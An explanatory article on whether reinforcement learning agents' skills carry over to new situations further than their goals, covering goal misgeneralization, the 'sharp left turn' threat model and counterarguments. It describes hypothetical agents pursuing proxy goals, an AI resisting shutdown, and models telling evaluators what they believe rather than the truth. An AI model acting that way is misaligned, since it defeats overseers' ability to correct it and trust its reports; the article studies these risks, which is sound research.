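# Do capabilities generalize further than goals in generally capable reinforcement learning agents?

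## What does it mean for capabilities to generalize further than goals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, control robots and, in combination with language models, write software. A system that has practiced on enough different tasks can often handle tasks it has never seen, but it may not still pursue what its designers wanted. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicts that at some point an AI's capabilities will start to work far outside its training while its alignment (roughly, its tendency to do what its designers intend) will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He has much stronger systems in mind than a program that runs through mazes, but researchers can use such a program to measure skill and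 goal separately.

### How reinforcement learning works

An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. It receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses. In current systems that rule is a neural network, and what the network does depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, given the state before it, the action, and the state after it. Training aims at a policy with a high expected return, which is the average over possible runs of

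R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes late reward count for less than early reward.

A simulated mouse in a maze might earn a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 otherwise. Each arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese is a level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes training as sampling levels from a training distribution, which sets the probability of each level. If there are only a few levels, an agent can do well by memorizing sequences of moves. Designers therefore use procedural generation, in which an algorithm produces the levels. The agent rarely sees the same level twice, so it has to learn something that works across levels, such as how to find a way around walls.

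A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained in and the ones it faces now. For example, the mazes may be larger, or the cheese may be in a new place. An agent shows capability generalization if it is still skilled at bringing about outcomes after such a shift.

### The reward and the goal

An agent trained on a reward may end up wanting something other than the reward or what its designers intended. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the agent acts for a while, and the algorithm then adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable in similar situations. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) describes an agent whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The button press strengthens whatever computations got the trash into the can, such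 as recognizing trash and moving toward it, and these need not refer to the button. Turner adds that selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies it. If the target is the only red object in every training level, an algorithm that favors reaching the target equally favors reaching red objects.

Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, and not everyone accepts the general point. According to a LessWrong forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The argument about generalization requires only that reward in training does not determine a single goal.

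The intended goal is what the designers reward in training and want the agent to pursue everywhere. The learned goal is the one that best describes what the trained agent competently pursues. The two may differ unnoticed if the agent learns a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but not in some new situations. For example, if the cheese in a maze is always in the top right corner during training, "go to the top right corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A distinguishing level is one in which pursuing the proxy earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal, such as any maze with the cheese well away from the corner.

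The reward function in this example is correct. With a faulty reward function, an agent can score very well while doing something nobody wanted, which is a separate problem known as reward hacking or specification gaming. An agent that has learned the wrong goal scores badly on the training reward as soon as it reaches levels where that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior.

### What can happen after a shift

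Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the possibilities with a policy that solves a maze whose start and goal never move. Once they do move, the policy may still go to the goal, wherever it now is. It may go just as reliably to the place where the goal used to be. Or it may turn out to have memorized one route, and flounder as soon as it starts from a different square. For the mouse and the cheese, the outcomes look like this:

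| After the shift | What the mouse does | Reward | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and goal both carry | Finds the cheese wherever it lies | High | Intended generalization |
| Skill carries, goal does not | Goes efficiently to the corner and ignores the cheese | Low | Goal misgeneralization |
| Skill fails | Gets stuck or wanders | Low | Capability misgeneralization |

After a distribution shift, a mouse could still seek the cheese but lack the skill to reach it. We could then infer little about its goal from its behavior, because a mouse stuck against a wall might have been heading anywhere. Evidence about goals therefore comes almost entirely from agents that remain capable after the shift.

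"Capabilities generalize further than goals" is the claim that, as situations become less like training, an agent stops pursuing the intended goal before it loses its skills. Langosco and colleagues think this may be more dangerous than losing the skills first, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas an agent pursuing the wrong objective can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

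### A hundred mazes

Researchers cannot use average reward to distinguish these failures. In a hypothetical example, two agents, A and B, train only in mazes with the cheese in the top right corner. A researcher then tests both in the same 100 new mazes, all with the cheese somewhere else, and records whether each agent first reaches the cheese, the top right corner, or neither before time runs out.

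| Invented results, 100 test mazes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cheese | 12 | 40 |
| Reaches the corner | 85 | 5 |
| Reaches neither | 3 | 55 |
| Average reward | 0.12 | 0.40 |

B earns much more reward than A, but A is about twice as reliable at getting through an unfamiliar maze. A reached one of the two places in 97 mazes, and B in only 45. A scores low because it usually goes to the wrong place, with 85 of its 97 arrivals (88%) at the corner. The bottom row alone doesn't distinguish this from poor maze-solving. B made 40 of its 45 arrivals (89%) at the cheese, so its goal, as far as its behavior reveals one, seems to be the intended one, and its problem seems to be a lack of skill. We can infer little from the 55 mazes where B reached neither place.

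Some of these successes may be accidental. A mouse heading for the corner will sometimes run into the cheese on the way, so A's 12 successes may not reflect any pull toward cheese. If the cheese was usually closer to the start than the corner was, some of B's 40 successes could have come from wandering. A researcher would want to know how often an agent that cannot see the cheese reaches it anyway.

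Some experiments keep this kind of tally. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) place each trained agent in mazes that contain two objects and run 100 episodes for every pair of objects. They record the share of episodes in which the agent reaches each object first, and the share in which it reaches neither within 200 steps. Readers can't recover these shares from an experiment that reports only average reward.

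### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Both standard definitions try to capture what is wrong with agent A. For Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization when it earns low reward in the new environment and its behavior there is still goal-directed. To make "goal-directed" precise they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what happened in a run. One explanation treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function R. The other treats it as a device d, a mechanism that maps states to actions with no goal behind it. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

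p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior weight on each possible reward function or device. A common choice makes p(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that trajectories with higher reward under R are more probable. The behavior counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. The same calculation also identifies the reward functions that best fit the behavior, and hence the probable learned goal, which Langosco and colleagues call the behavioral objective.

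Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small gridworld where every accessible square was a possible goal. The policy that kept going to the goal's old position was classed as an agent with probability 0.9999, while the policy that had memorized its route got 0.07. The test can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill, but the policy that found the goal wherever it was placed also scored 0.9999, so distinguishing a wrong goal from the right one requires the reward as well. In large environments the calculation becomes intractable, and a useful prior over goals is hard to define, so for their video game experiments they used a simpler standard, showing that a plausible proxy explained what the agent did.

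*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system and adds the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. A model counts as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning, relative to learning the task from scratch, to perform it well. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with a different goal instead. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or to desire it.

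Agent A almost certainly qualifies under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, since it earned low reward and made 85 purposeful trips to the corner. Those results don't settle whether it qualifies under the definition of Shah and colleagues, which adds a condition about how much brief retraining would help. If A has learned only to work its way up and to the right around obstacles, brief retraining on mazes with scattered cheese would help it hardly more than it would help a fresh network, and its failure would be one of capability. If a few such mazes turned A into a good cheese-finder, then it already had the skill and only its goal was wrong. The added condition seems right in principle, because the claim at issue is that an agent has the skill to do what its designers want and uses it for something else. But Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and they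 give no number for how quick the tuning has to be. An experiment without retraining supports only the weaker claim that the agent competently did the wrong thing.

### Goals in the weights and goals in the input

The mouse sees the maze but receives no instructions, so any goal it has lies in its weights, and only further training can change it. A goal-conditioned agent receives both an observation and a description of its current goal, such as "reach the cheese", so one set of weights can be used for many goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention 2023 work by Starace that uses descriptions in ordinary language to steer agents toward the right generalization. DeepMind's XLand agents and most agents built on language models also receive their goals as input, as does the system Soares imagines, whose operators describe its objective in English.

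An agent that is given a description of its goal can still pursue the wrong one, because its disposition to act on the description is learned, and training may have produced a slightly different disposition. In another invented example, an agent hears "reach the cheese" only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, and "reach the key" only in mazes with the key by the door. It might learn that the word "cheese" means the corner. It would then follow every instruction correctly in training, but go to the corner when told to reach cheese that had been placed elsewhere.

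Success by a goal-conditioned agent is also harder to interpret. To carry out a new instruction, the agent must both understand the description and act on it, and a single score mixes the two. For an agent with its goal in the weights, the question is whether one fixed goal persists in a new setting, whereas for a goal-conditioned agent it is whether the agent still follows the description when the situation also offers something that used to accompany the described goal. A high score on new tasks answers that question only if, in some of them, pursuing the other thing would not satisfy the description.

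### Three readings of the claim

People who say that capabilities generalize further than goals may mean that this can happen, that it usually happens, or that the gap between the two grows as agents become more capable or their training becomes broader. These claims need very different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that the gap can occur. One well-made experiment is enough, and there is also a proof. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misgeneralization for idealized agents. Such an agent misgeneralizes if it acts optimally for the intended goal throughout training but, in new conditions, acts optimally for another goal and does very badly by the intended one. The paper shows that if two goals call for the same optimal behavior in training but diverge sharply elsewhere, a training method that could return any agent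 that is optimal in training could return one that misgeneralizes. The proof does not give a probability for this outcome, and when several agents do equally well in training, real training methods are more likely to produce some of them than others.

How often the gap occurs depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on one solution when several fit the data. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not predict which goal training will produce. They also say that many of their examples reveal little about how likely the failure is in practice, because they built those examples to display it. To show that the gap is typical, researchers would need to test agents on a range of tasks and distribution shifts that were not chosen for producing it.

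Whether the gap grows is the hardest to test, partly because greater capability may widen it while broader training may narrow it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what its actions will lead to and one that estimates how much reward would follow. Better predictions make the agent less likely to blunder, but if the reward model is biased, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. Ngo and colleagues expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many of the accidental correlations that produce proxy goals, although a correlation that holds across many real tasks, such as the usefulness of acquiring resources, might survive.

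An agent that does nothing competently cannot misgeneralize its goal under either standard definition, so some rise in goal misgeneralization with skill is guaranteed by the way researchers count it. A more informative test would compare agents whose skills already carry over to the new situations, and measure whether the stronger or more broadly trained ones pursue the intended goal there more or less often. In 2022, Shah and colleagues still listed the effect of scale among the things they wanted others to study. A video of an agent running straight past its target shows that the gap can occur, but not how often it occurs or whether it grows, so each piece of evidence has to be checked against each of the three readings separately.

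## Why would skills transfer further than goals?

Soares's prediction of a sharp left turn implies the two stronger readings of the claim, that the gap is typical and that it grows with capability. Other writers have since argued for the same conclusion, and some of their arguments would hold even if Soares were wrong about how AI will develop.

### Soares's argument

Soares starts by guessing that a team will at some point train an AI whose skills carry so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects the AI to achieve its most impressive feats without being trained on them, just as humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and he doesn't assume that the AI rewrites its own code.

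Soares argues that skills would transfer because very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about adding up and sharing out apples. He calls good capabilities an "attractor well", meaning that training tends to end up there from many starting points. Reaching the well doesn't determine the AI's objective, because an agent can reason well in pursuit of almost any objective. He sees nothing of similar strength pulling that objective toward the one its designers prefer.

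The last step in the argument is that growing skill breaks safeguards that used to work. Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in many video games and simulations to pursue an objective described in English. It also trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system suddenly becomes much more capable. Its training against convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still holds, but its training to accept shutdown fails. Avoiding wishful thinking helps an agent achieve almost any objective, whereas most objectives are harder to achieve after a shutdown, so Soares expects a capable enough agent to try to prevent one.

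A commenter under Soares's post questioned the timing. Accurate thinking and coherent pursuit of goals may both have a logical structure, but an agent might come close to the first long before the second. The commenter compares this to someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy are equivalent and predicted that people with vast amounts of energy would soon be creating vast amounts of matter. The equivalence is real, but the conversion rate makes the prediction false. An AI could similarly become a superhuman scientist without having a consistent tendency to resist shutdown. The last step of Soares's argument requires both to develop at roughly the same time, which he doesn't argue for in the post.

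### Three component claims

Four of the researchers who defined goal misgeneralization with Shah also tried to make Soares's argument more concrete. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022) divide it into three claims:

1. An AI's capabilities will generalize to many domains without special tuning for each.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
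3. Humans won't be able to prevent the transition or align the system through it, either because it happens too fast or because they notice and make no progress.

They treat two additions to the first claim as optional: that skills in all domains will generalize at the same time, and that this will happen in a sudden jump. Both would make the danger worse.

Krakovna and colleagues trace the supporting arguments to "AGI Ruin", a numbered list by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He makes the central argument in item 22, that general intelligence has a simple core because one method of revising beliefs and choosing what to do works better than any other, whereas alignment has no comparably simple core. Soares expresses much the same idea with his well and its free parameter. Yudkowsky also argues that gains in different capabilities go together (item 15) and that corrigibility, roughly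 an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, runs against the nature of a capable agent (item 23). The third claim rests on item 4, that people can't coordinate to avoid building such systems, which experiments on game-playing agents can neither support nor refute.

For the first claim, Krakovna and colleagues suggest ways an AI could learn outside the training algorithm. It might write documents to itself, or training might produce a general learning procedure that replaces many separate rules of thumb. Capabilities could jump suddenly if many skills depended on a single missing one, such as knowledge of the system's own place in the world. They left mechanisms for the second claim, which concerns goals, to a later post. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's post, says that many readers miss his mechanisms and take him to be merely observing that capabilities have generalized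 more than alignment.

### The world corrects beliefs but not goals

An agent with a false belief will eventually see its plans fail. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post from the company Goodfire AI, gives the example of a model that can calculate logarithms but has learned a false rule from its training data, that the answer almost always starts with a 2. Using the rule causes errors in whatever depends on the answer, such as code that won't compile or a simulated bridge that behaves wrongly in a storm. A capable model can trace the error to the logarithm and recalculate without the rule. It can do this without supervision because it needs correct logarithms whatever its goal.

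The post contrasts this with a model that designers trained to be kind, using ratings that sometimes rewarded flattery. Suppose the model now values both doing things that seem kind and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but noticing it doesn't cause any of its plans to fail. If it changes its desires, it will do so according to its current desires. It might drop the flattery, drop the kindness, or merge the two into something new. A desire to value whatever its trainers intended would help, but the trainers would first have to instill that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the others.

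One objection is that training does correct goals. In a follow-up post, Soares attributes a version of this objection to a fictional Vivek Hebbar, based on a conversation with the real one. The fictional Hebbar argues that if the reward function is right, every weight update carries some information about how to achieve things and some about what to achieve, so enough training should produce an agent that is both capable and aligned. Soares replies that he expects much of an AI's skill to come from sources other than these updates, the way humans get much of their ability from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes.

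Hebbar's point seems right as long as the designers' reward continues and the wrong goal earns the agent less of it. An agent that runs to the corner of a maze will stop doing so if training continues in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The asymmetry appears when the agent keeps learning without that reward, or when both goals earn the same reward. Designers can't easily extend the reward to every situation. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Will capabilities generalise more*, a crude feedback signal for alignment, such as human approval, is easy to invent but fails under enough optimization pressure.

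The asymmetry between skills and goals is also narrower for an agent that receives its goal as a description. The designers' intended meaning of "reach the cheese" is a fact about the world, so the agent can correct a false belief about it like any other. The asymmetry remains only in the agent's disposition to act on that belief, which is not corrected in this way.

### Many goals fit the same training

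The Goodfire post also argues that general skill is a broad target for training. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it performs. General skills reduce the loss on almost any task, so training can produce them even if the designers misunderstand their own environment. For example, if engineers mean to teach a model weather data but accidentally train it on Spanish Wikipedia, it will recite weather data less well than they hoped but still know more than before. A particular goal is a much narrower target, because many other goals may reduce the loss equally well.

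The impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues, their Lemma 1, makes the second half of this argument precise. Let S be the set of training distributions and U the training reward. They define an agent as a map Γ that assigns a policy Γ(σ) to every distribution σ, inside S or outside it. The agent is robustly capable on S if Γ(σ) is optimal for U for every σ in S. Let Ũ be some other goal. The lemma has three assumptions:

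- **Ambiguity.** For every σ in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for U and for Ũ.
- **Substantial divergence.** For some distribution σ* outside S, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.
- **Indifference.** The training method may return any agent that is robustly capable on S.

The proof constructs an agent Γ′ that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. Γ′ is also optimal for U throughout S, by ambiguity, so it is robustly capable on S. Training may return Γ′, by indifference. Under σ*, Γ′ still acts optimally for Ũ and therefore scores very badly on U, which is goal misgeneralization. In the mouse example, S contains only mazes with the cheese in the top right corner, U rewards reaching the cheese, Ũ rewards reaching the corner, and the cheese is somewhere else under σ*.

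Ambiguity is a demanding condition. If even a small share of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, the corner-running policy is no longer optimal for U, and the lemma doesn't apply. A real training method might still return that policy, since such methods often stop short of the optimum. Indifference is demanding too. Friedl and colleagues define it by what a method may return "for all the developers know", so it partly describes the developers' ignorance. A real method could have a strong and consistent bias toward cheese-seeking policies that nobody had yet discovered.

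More importantly, the lemma doesn't show that goals generalize worse than skills. The definition of robust capability on S doesn't restrict what an agent does outside S. An agent that acts perfectly in every training maze and walks into walls everywhere else satisfies it, so an indifferent method may return that agent as well. To get an asymmetry, one must also assume that real training favors general skill over memorization but doesn't favor the intended goal over its proxies to the same degree. This assumption about inductive biases needs evidence from trained networks.

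The part about skill has some theoretical support. Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem by Richens and Everitt. It shows that, in almost all environments of a certain type, an agent's internal model must approach the true causal structure as the agent approaches optimal behavior under every shift. Performance across enough situations therefore determines an agent's beliefs. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't show that performance determines the goal in the same way. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision affects nothing but its reward, which excludes a mouse that changes its own position with every step. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to tasks in which decisions have further effects.

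The Goodfire post also makes the stronger claim that training will often select against the intended goal. For example, an AI with humanlike empathy might spend some of its effort wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its time. It would then lose out to an AI with a stranger goal that didn't distract it from the problems. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result about honesty. If the evaluator who rewards an agent's answers makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that is optimal in training tells the evaluator what the evaluator believes, even when the agent has better information. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, this outcome is possible but not certain.

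These stronger results concern faulty rewards. Ngo and colleagues distinguish faulty rewards from accidental correlations when they list reasons why a wrong goal might be consistently correlated with reward. Supervisors may repeatedly reward answers that match their own false beliefs, an agent may learn to care about the recorded reward itself, or a wrong goal may happen to correlate with a correct reward. Only the last of these applies to the cheese maze.

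### Better planning for a wrong goal

The argument from planning concerns how further skill affects an agent that has already learned a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues illustrate it with PlaNet, an agent that Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018. PlaNet estimates the current state from its observations and generates many possible sequences of actions. Its transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the states that each sequence would lead to, and its reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), estimates the reward in those states. PlaNet then refines its plan toward the sequences with the highest estimated total reward.

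Suppose a mouse plans this way in 100 new mazes. Its reward model wrongly ranks the corner above the cheese in 80 of them and ranks the cheese higher in the other 20. The mouse reaches its chosen target half the time with a poor transition model and 95% of the time with a good one.

| Invented results, 100 test mazes | Poor transition model | Good transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the corner | 40 | 76 |
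| Reaches the cheese | 10 | 19 |
| Reaches neither | 50 | 5 |
| Average reward, corner harmless | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Average reward, corner costs 1 | −0.30 | −0.57 |

Better predictions nearly double the visits to the corner, but 80% of arrivals are at the corner in both columns. If the corner is harmless, the better planner also earns more reward. It does worse only when reaching the wrong target is harmful enough to outweigh that gain. The argument is therefore most worrying for goals that cause harm when an agent achieves them, and tests in a cheese-and-corner maze will underestimate the problem.

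The separation between the two models may also help designers. Another commenter on Soares's post points out that evolution selects behavior directly, whereas a planning AI has a world model, a reward function and a plan. The AI can test its plans against the world model in any scenario, as far as its computing power allows, so the main part that can generalize badly is the reward function. The commenter thinks this makes alignment generalize better than it did in evolution, though "not nearly enough to solve the problem".

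### The analogy with human evolution

Soares's central example is natural selection, which favored ancestors who left more copies of their genes. Those ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and they couldn't have reasoned about genetic fitness. Their descendants can, yet they invented condoms and would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. Human skills, meanwhile, extended to domains that played no part in natural selection. Soares calls this the only real example of intelligence being developed that we can observe.

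The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks the example provides no evidence about AI. His first objection is that culture fully explains the sudden rise in human capabilities. Without culture, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Culture let some of what humans learned survive them. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

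AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of starting vast numbers of learners from scratch and then deleting them. Pope argues that to repeat what happened in evolution, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective doesn't refer to human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Developers have no reason to do this because it is inefficient. In one well-known meta-learning method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of it.

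Pope's second objection is that human desires aren't an example of goals failing to carry over after a shift, because such an example would require a single trained system that meets new inputs. Each person's brain today learns from scratch in modern conditions, from built-in rewards that never referred to genetic fitness, so comparing ancestral and modern humans means comparing two different training runs.

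He thinks rapid progress in AI is possible, because AIs might speed up AI research or gather their own training data. He considers the second riskier because it could gradually pull an AI's values away from human ones. But he expects alignment techniques mostly to keep working. He compares eight of them with eleven recent capability advances and expects no catastrophic interference between any pair, with a partial exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. He also wants researchers to measure the interference, since the alignment techniques and the capability advances already exist.

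Some replies dispute Pope's history. One reader argues that culture may explain how modern human behavior began but not the second leap, which came once enough such humans lived together, and that general facts about intelligence may explain both. Pope's account can explain at least part of the second leap, because more people sharing what they know would also accumulate knowledge faster. Another reader accepts that the advances on Pope's list won't break alignment techniques, but calls them relatively small and argues that in a period of large advances, more of a system changes at once, so techniques designed for its predecessor become more brittle.

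Soares's answer to the imaginary Hebbar also applies here. He and Pope agree that much of human capability lies in culture rather than in genes. They disagree about whether AIs will acquire much of their skill through a similar process that their trainers don't supervise. An AI that learns from its own notes would be a modest example of such a process. It wouldn't have the billionfold imbalance that Pope thinks made the human leap so sharp, but a smaller imbalance could still improve an agent's skills without changing its goals.

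Another objection is that nobody was trying to make humans care about genetic fitness as they evolved, so evolution's failure to produce that goal is weak evidence about designers who do try. Soares's defenders respond that nobody was trying to make humans good at nuclear physics or chess either, and those skills appeared anyway. They have a fair point that intelligence can bring skills nobody aimed for. This doesn't show that deliberate training for a goal fails, and the defenders don't claim it does.

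The other arguments are almost as strong without the evolution analogy. The Goodfire post uses evolution to illustrate its argument about feedback, noting that people try to suppress a rush of adrenaline before a math test but don't try to correct their desire for sex. The argument doesn't need that example. Evolution doesn't appear in Lemma 1 or the argument about planning. Dropping the analogy does more to weaken the idea of a sudden leap in many domains at once, which has no other historical example and would have to rest on mechanisms such as Krakovna and colleagues' single missing skill.

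### What game-playing agents can test

Three of these arguments make predictions that researchers can check in games.

| Argument | What the experiment needs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The world corrects beliefs but not goals | An agent that keeps learning in new levels without the designers' reward | It gets better at finding its way but keeps heading for the same kind of target |
| Many goals fit the same training | Agents with equal training reward, tested in distinguishing levels | They remain skilled, but some pursue a proxy, and fewer do so if training included distinguishing levels |
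| Better planning serves a wrong goal | A planning agent whose world model improves while its reward model stays fixed | It reaches the wrong target more often, without choosing it more often |

The argument that feedback from the world corrects an agent's beliefs but not its goals can be tested only on an agent that can still learn. In a standard test, researchers freeze the weights, so the agent can correct its beliefs only if it has a memory or has learned to adapt within an episode. If its choice of target also moved toward the intended goal, without any reward to guide it, that would count against the argument.

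The prediction about many goals is the easiest to test and the one that experiments with proxies address most directly. If every agent in a large experiment learned the intended goal from ambiguous training, Lemma 1 would still be true, but the inductive biases would have favored that goal, and the argument would be much weaker for agents of that kind.

To test the prediction about planning, researchers need to vary one model while holding the other fixed. That is simple in an agent built like PlaNet. Many game-playing agents, however, are a single network with no separate reward model, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much such networks plan internally. A stronger agent of this type differs from a weaker one in both skill and goal.

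The evolutionary analogy yields no separate prediction about trained agents, and Soares's full argument yields hardly any about agents this weak. In his story, OpenMind's systems behave well in every game before the sharp left turn, so good behavior in games wouldn't refute him. By the same reasoning, a mouse that runs to an empty corner shows that ambiguous training can produce a wrong goal, but it is weak evidence for his prediction about much stronger systems. Soares admits that, inconveniently, skeptics of his view may remain skeptical until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or AIs passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those thresholds in advance.

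## Why might goals transfer as far as skills, or further?

People have preferences about many things they don't know how to do. Hardly anyone could engineer a deadly virus, but most people are against doing so. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, uses this example to explain the view that goals generalize further than capabilities. On this view, if people can give an AI preferences, they can give it preferences about things that nobody can do yet, and those preferences could still guide the AI once it can do them. Byrnes associates the view with Pope, whose objections to the evolution analogy support it, and with the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues for it most directly.

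### Judging outcomes and producing them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model (the policy) to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A paper about this method conjectured in passing that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. Millidge, who starts from this remark in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), thinks something similar is true in general, because it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about.

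Millidge has theoretical reasons for this. Checking a proof, for example, generally takes much less computation than finding one. Similarly, one multiplication confirms that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but finding those factors by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions. He also notes that a reward model is often just a simple layer on top of a large model, and that it works well even though developers put little effort into training it.

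His other evidence comes from people. He thinks most human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't get it, and very few because they mistake bad situations for good ones. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

The human evidence is weaker than it looks. Byrnes mentions research on dangerous viruses, where he thinks the risk of lab leaks far outweighs the benefits. Governments fund this research, so it doesn't continue just because people lack the skill to stop it. And a child who wants sweets in every new kitchen has a goal that generalizes very well, but it may not be the goal her parents hoped for.

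The theoretical argument has the same problem. A mouse can recognize the corner of a maze as easily as it can recognize cheese, and recognizing either is easier than finding the way there. If goals are easy to recognize, we should expect the mouse to keep whatever goal it has learned, even in mazes that are too hard for it to solve, but this gives us no reason to think that the goal is cheese rather than the corner.

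The evidence from reward models also doesn't transfer well to an agent trained from scratch on a game. A simple layer can judge answers because the large model underneath has already learned a great deal from human text, whereas the game agent has learned only what helped it earn reward. Many game agents do learn a kind of judgment, a value function that estimates the total future reward from the current state. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that accurate estimates require details of the particular level that the best policy doesn't need. If one network learns both the value function and the policy, these details can make the policy generalize worse. This kind of judgment can therefore be harder than acting in such games. But a value function has to forecast what will happen later, while Millidge's argument is about judging an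 outcome that has already been described, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

### Caution when the agent is unsure

Millidge also argues that uncertainty about what is good is easier to handle than uncertainty about how to act. An agent that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine. Suppose it thinks a familiar plan is worth between 4 and 6, and an unfamiliar one between −10 and 30. It would choose the unfamiliar plan if it compared the midpoints, but the familiar one if it compared the worst cases. It may miss a large gain by choosing the familiar plan, but it avoids a possible disaster. Uncertainty about how to act has no such simple remedy, because an agent that never explores may not learn how to achieve anything difficult.

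Assuming the worst helps only if the agent is uncertain about the right thing. A mouse that has always found cheese in the top right corner has no reason to doubt that it should go there. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of failure in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which in standard training is always at the right-hand end. They let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and this consistently improved its performance. But when they used the agent's internal state to decide when it should ask, it asked only after making mistakes. Further analysis suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, in which case moving the coin couldn't make the agent more cautious.

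A model pretrained on human text is better placed, since its training text at least mentions coins and it might detect when "get the coin" and "go to the end" no longer require the same behavior. Even then, Millidge warns that a reward model may have errors that a policy can find if it optimizes directly against the reward model's scores, especially if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. This is close to the worry that an agent could plan well in pursuit of a wrong goal.

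### Using what a model already knows

In 2022, Ramana Kumar collected arguments on both sides of the question. Several of those for skills carrying further are Soares's and Yudkowsky's, but others concern human values and the way companies develop AI. Many have a natural opponent on the other side:

| Why skills might carry further | Why goals might keep up |
|---|---|
| The world follows fairly simple laws, but what people value does not | Designers need only direct the AI to values it already knows about |
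| Companies profit more from improving capabilities, and data about human preferences is expensive | A little preference data can already redirect a model that needed vast amounts of data to train |
| Alignment techniques are shallow, and a jump in capabilities would leave no time to improve them | Progress will be gradual, so designers can improve their techniques on slightly weaker systems |
| Plans that work have to overcome obstacles, including attempts to correct the AI | Useful systems may not pursue goals strongly, or may have no goals that can be separated from their skills |

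The first two arguments on the right depend on pretraining. Training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, for example, while fine-tuning it to summarize text cost only thousands. Millidge expects a model to learn human values with almost no extra training as it learns about the world, because people write about those values so much. He considers them relatively simple, which contradicts the first argument on the left.

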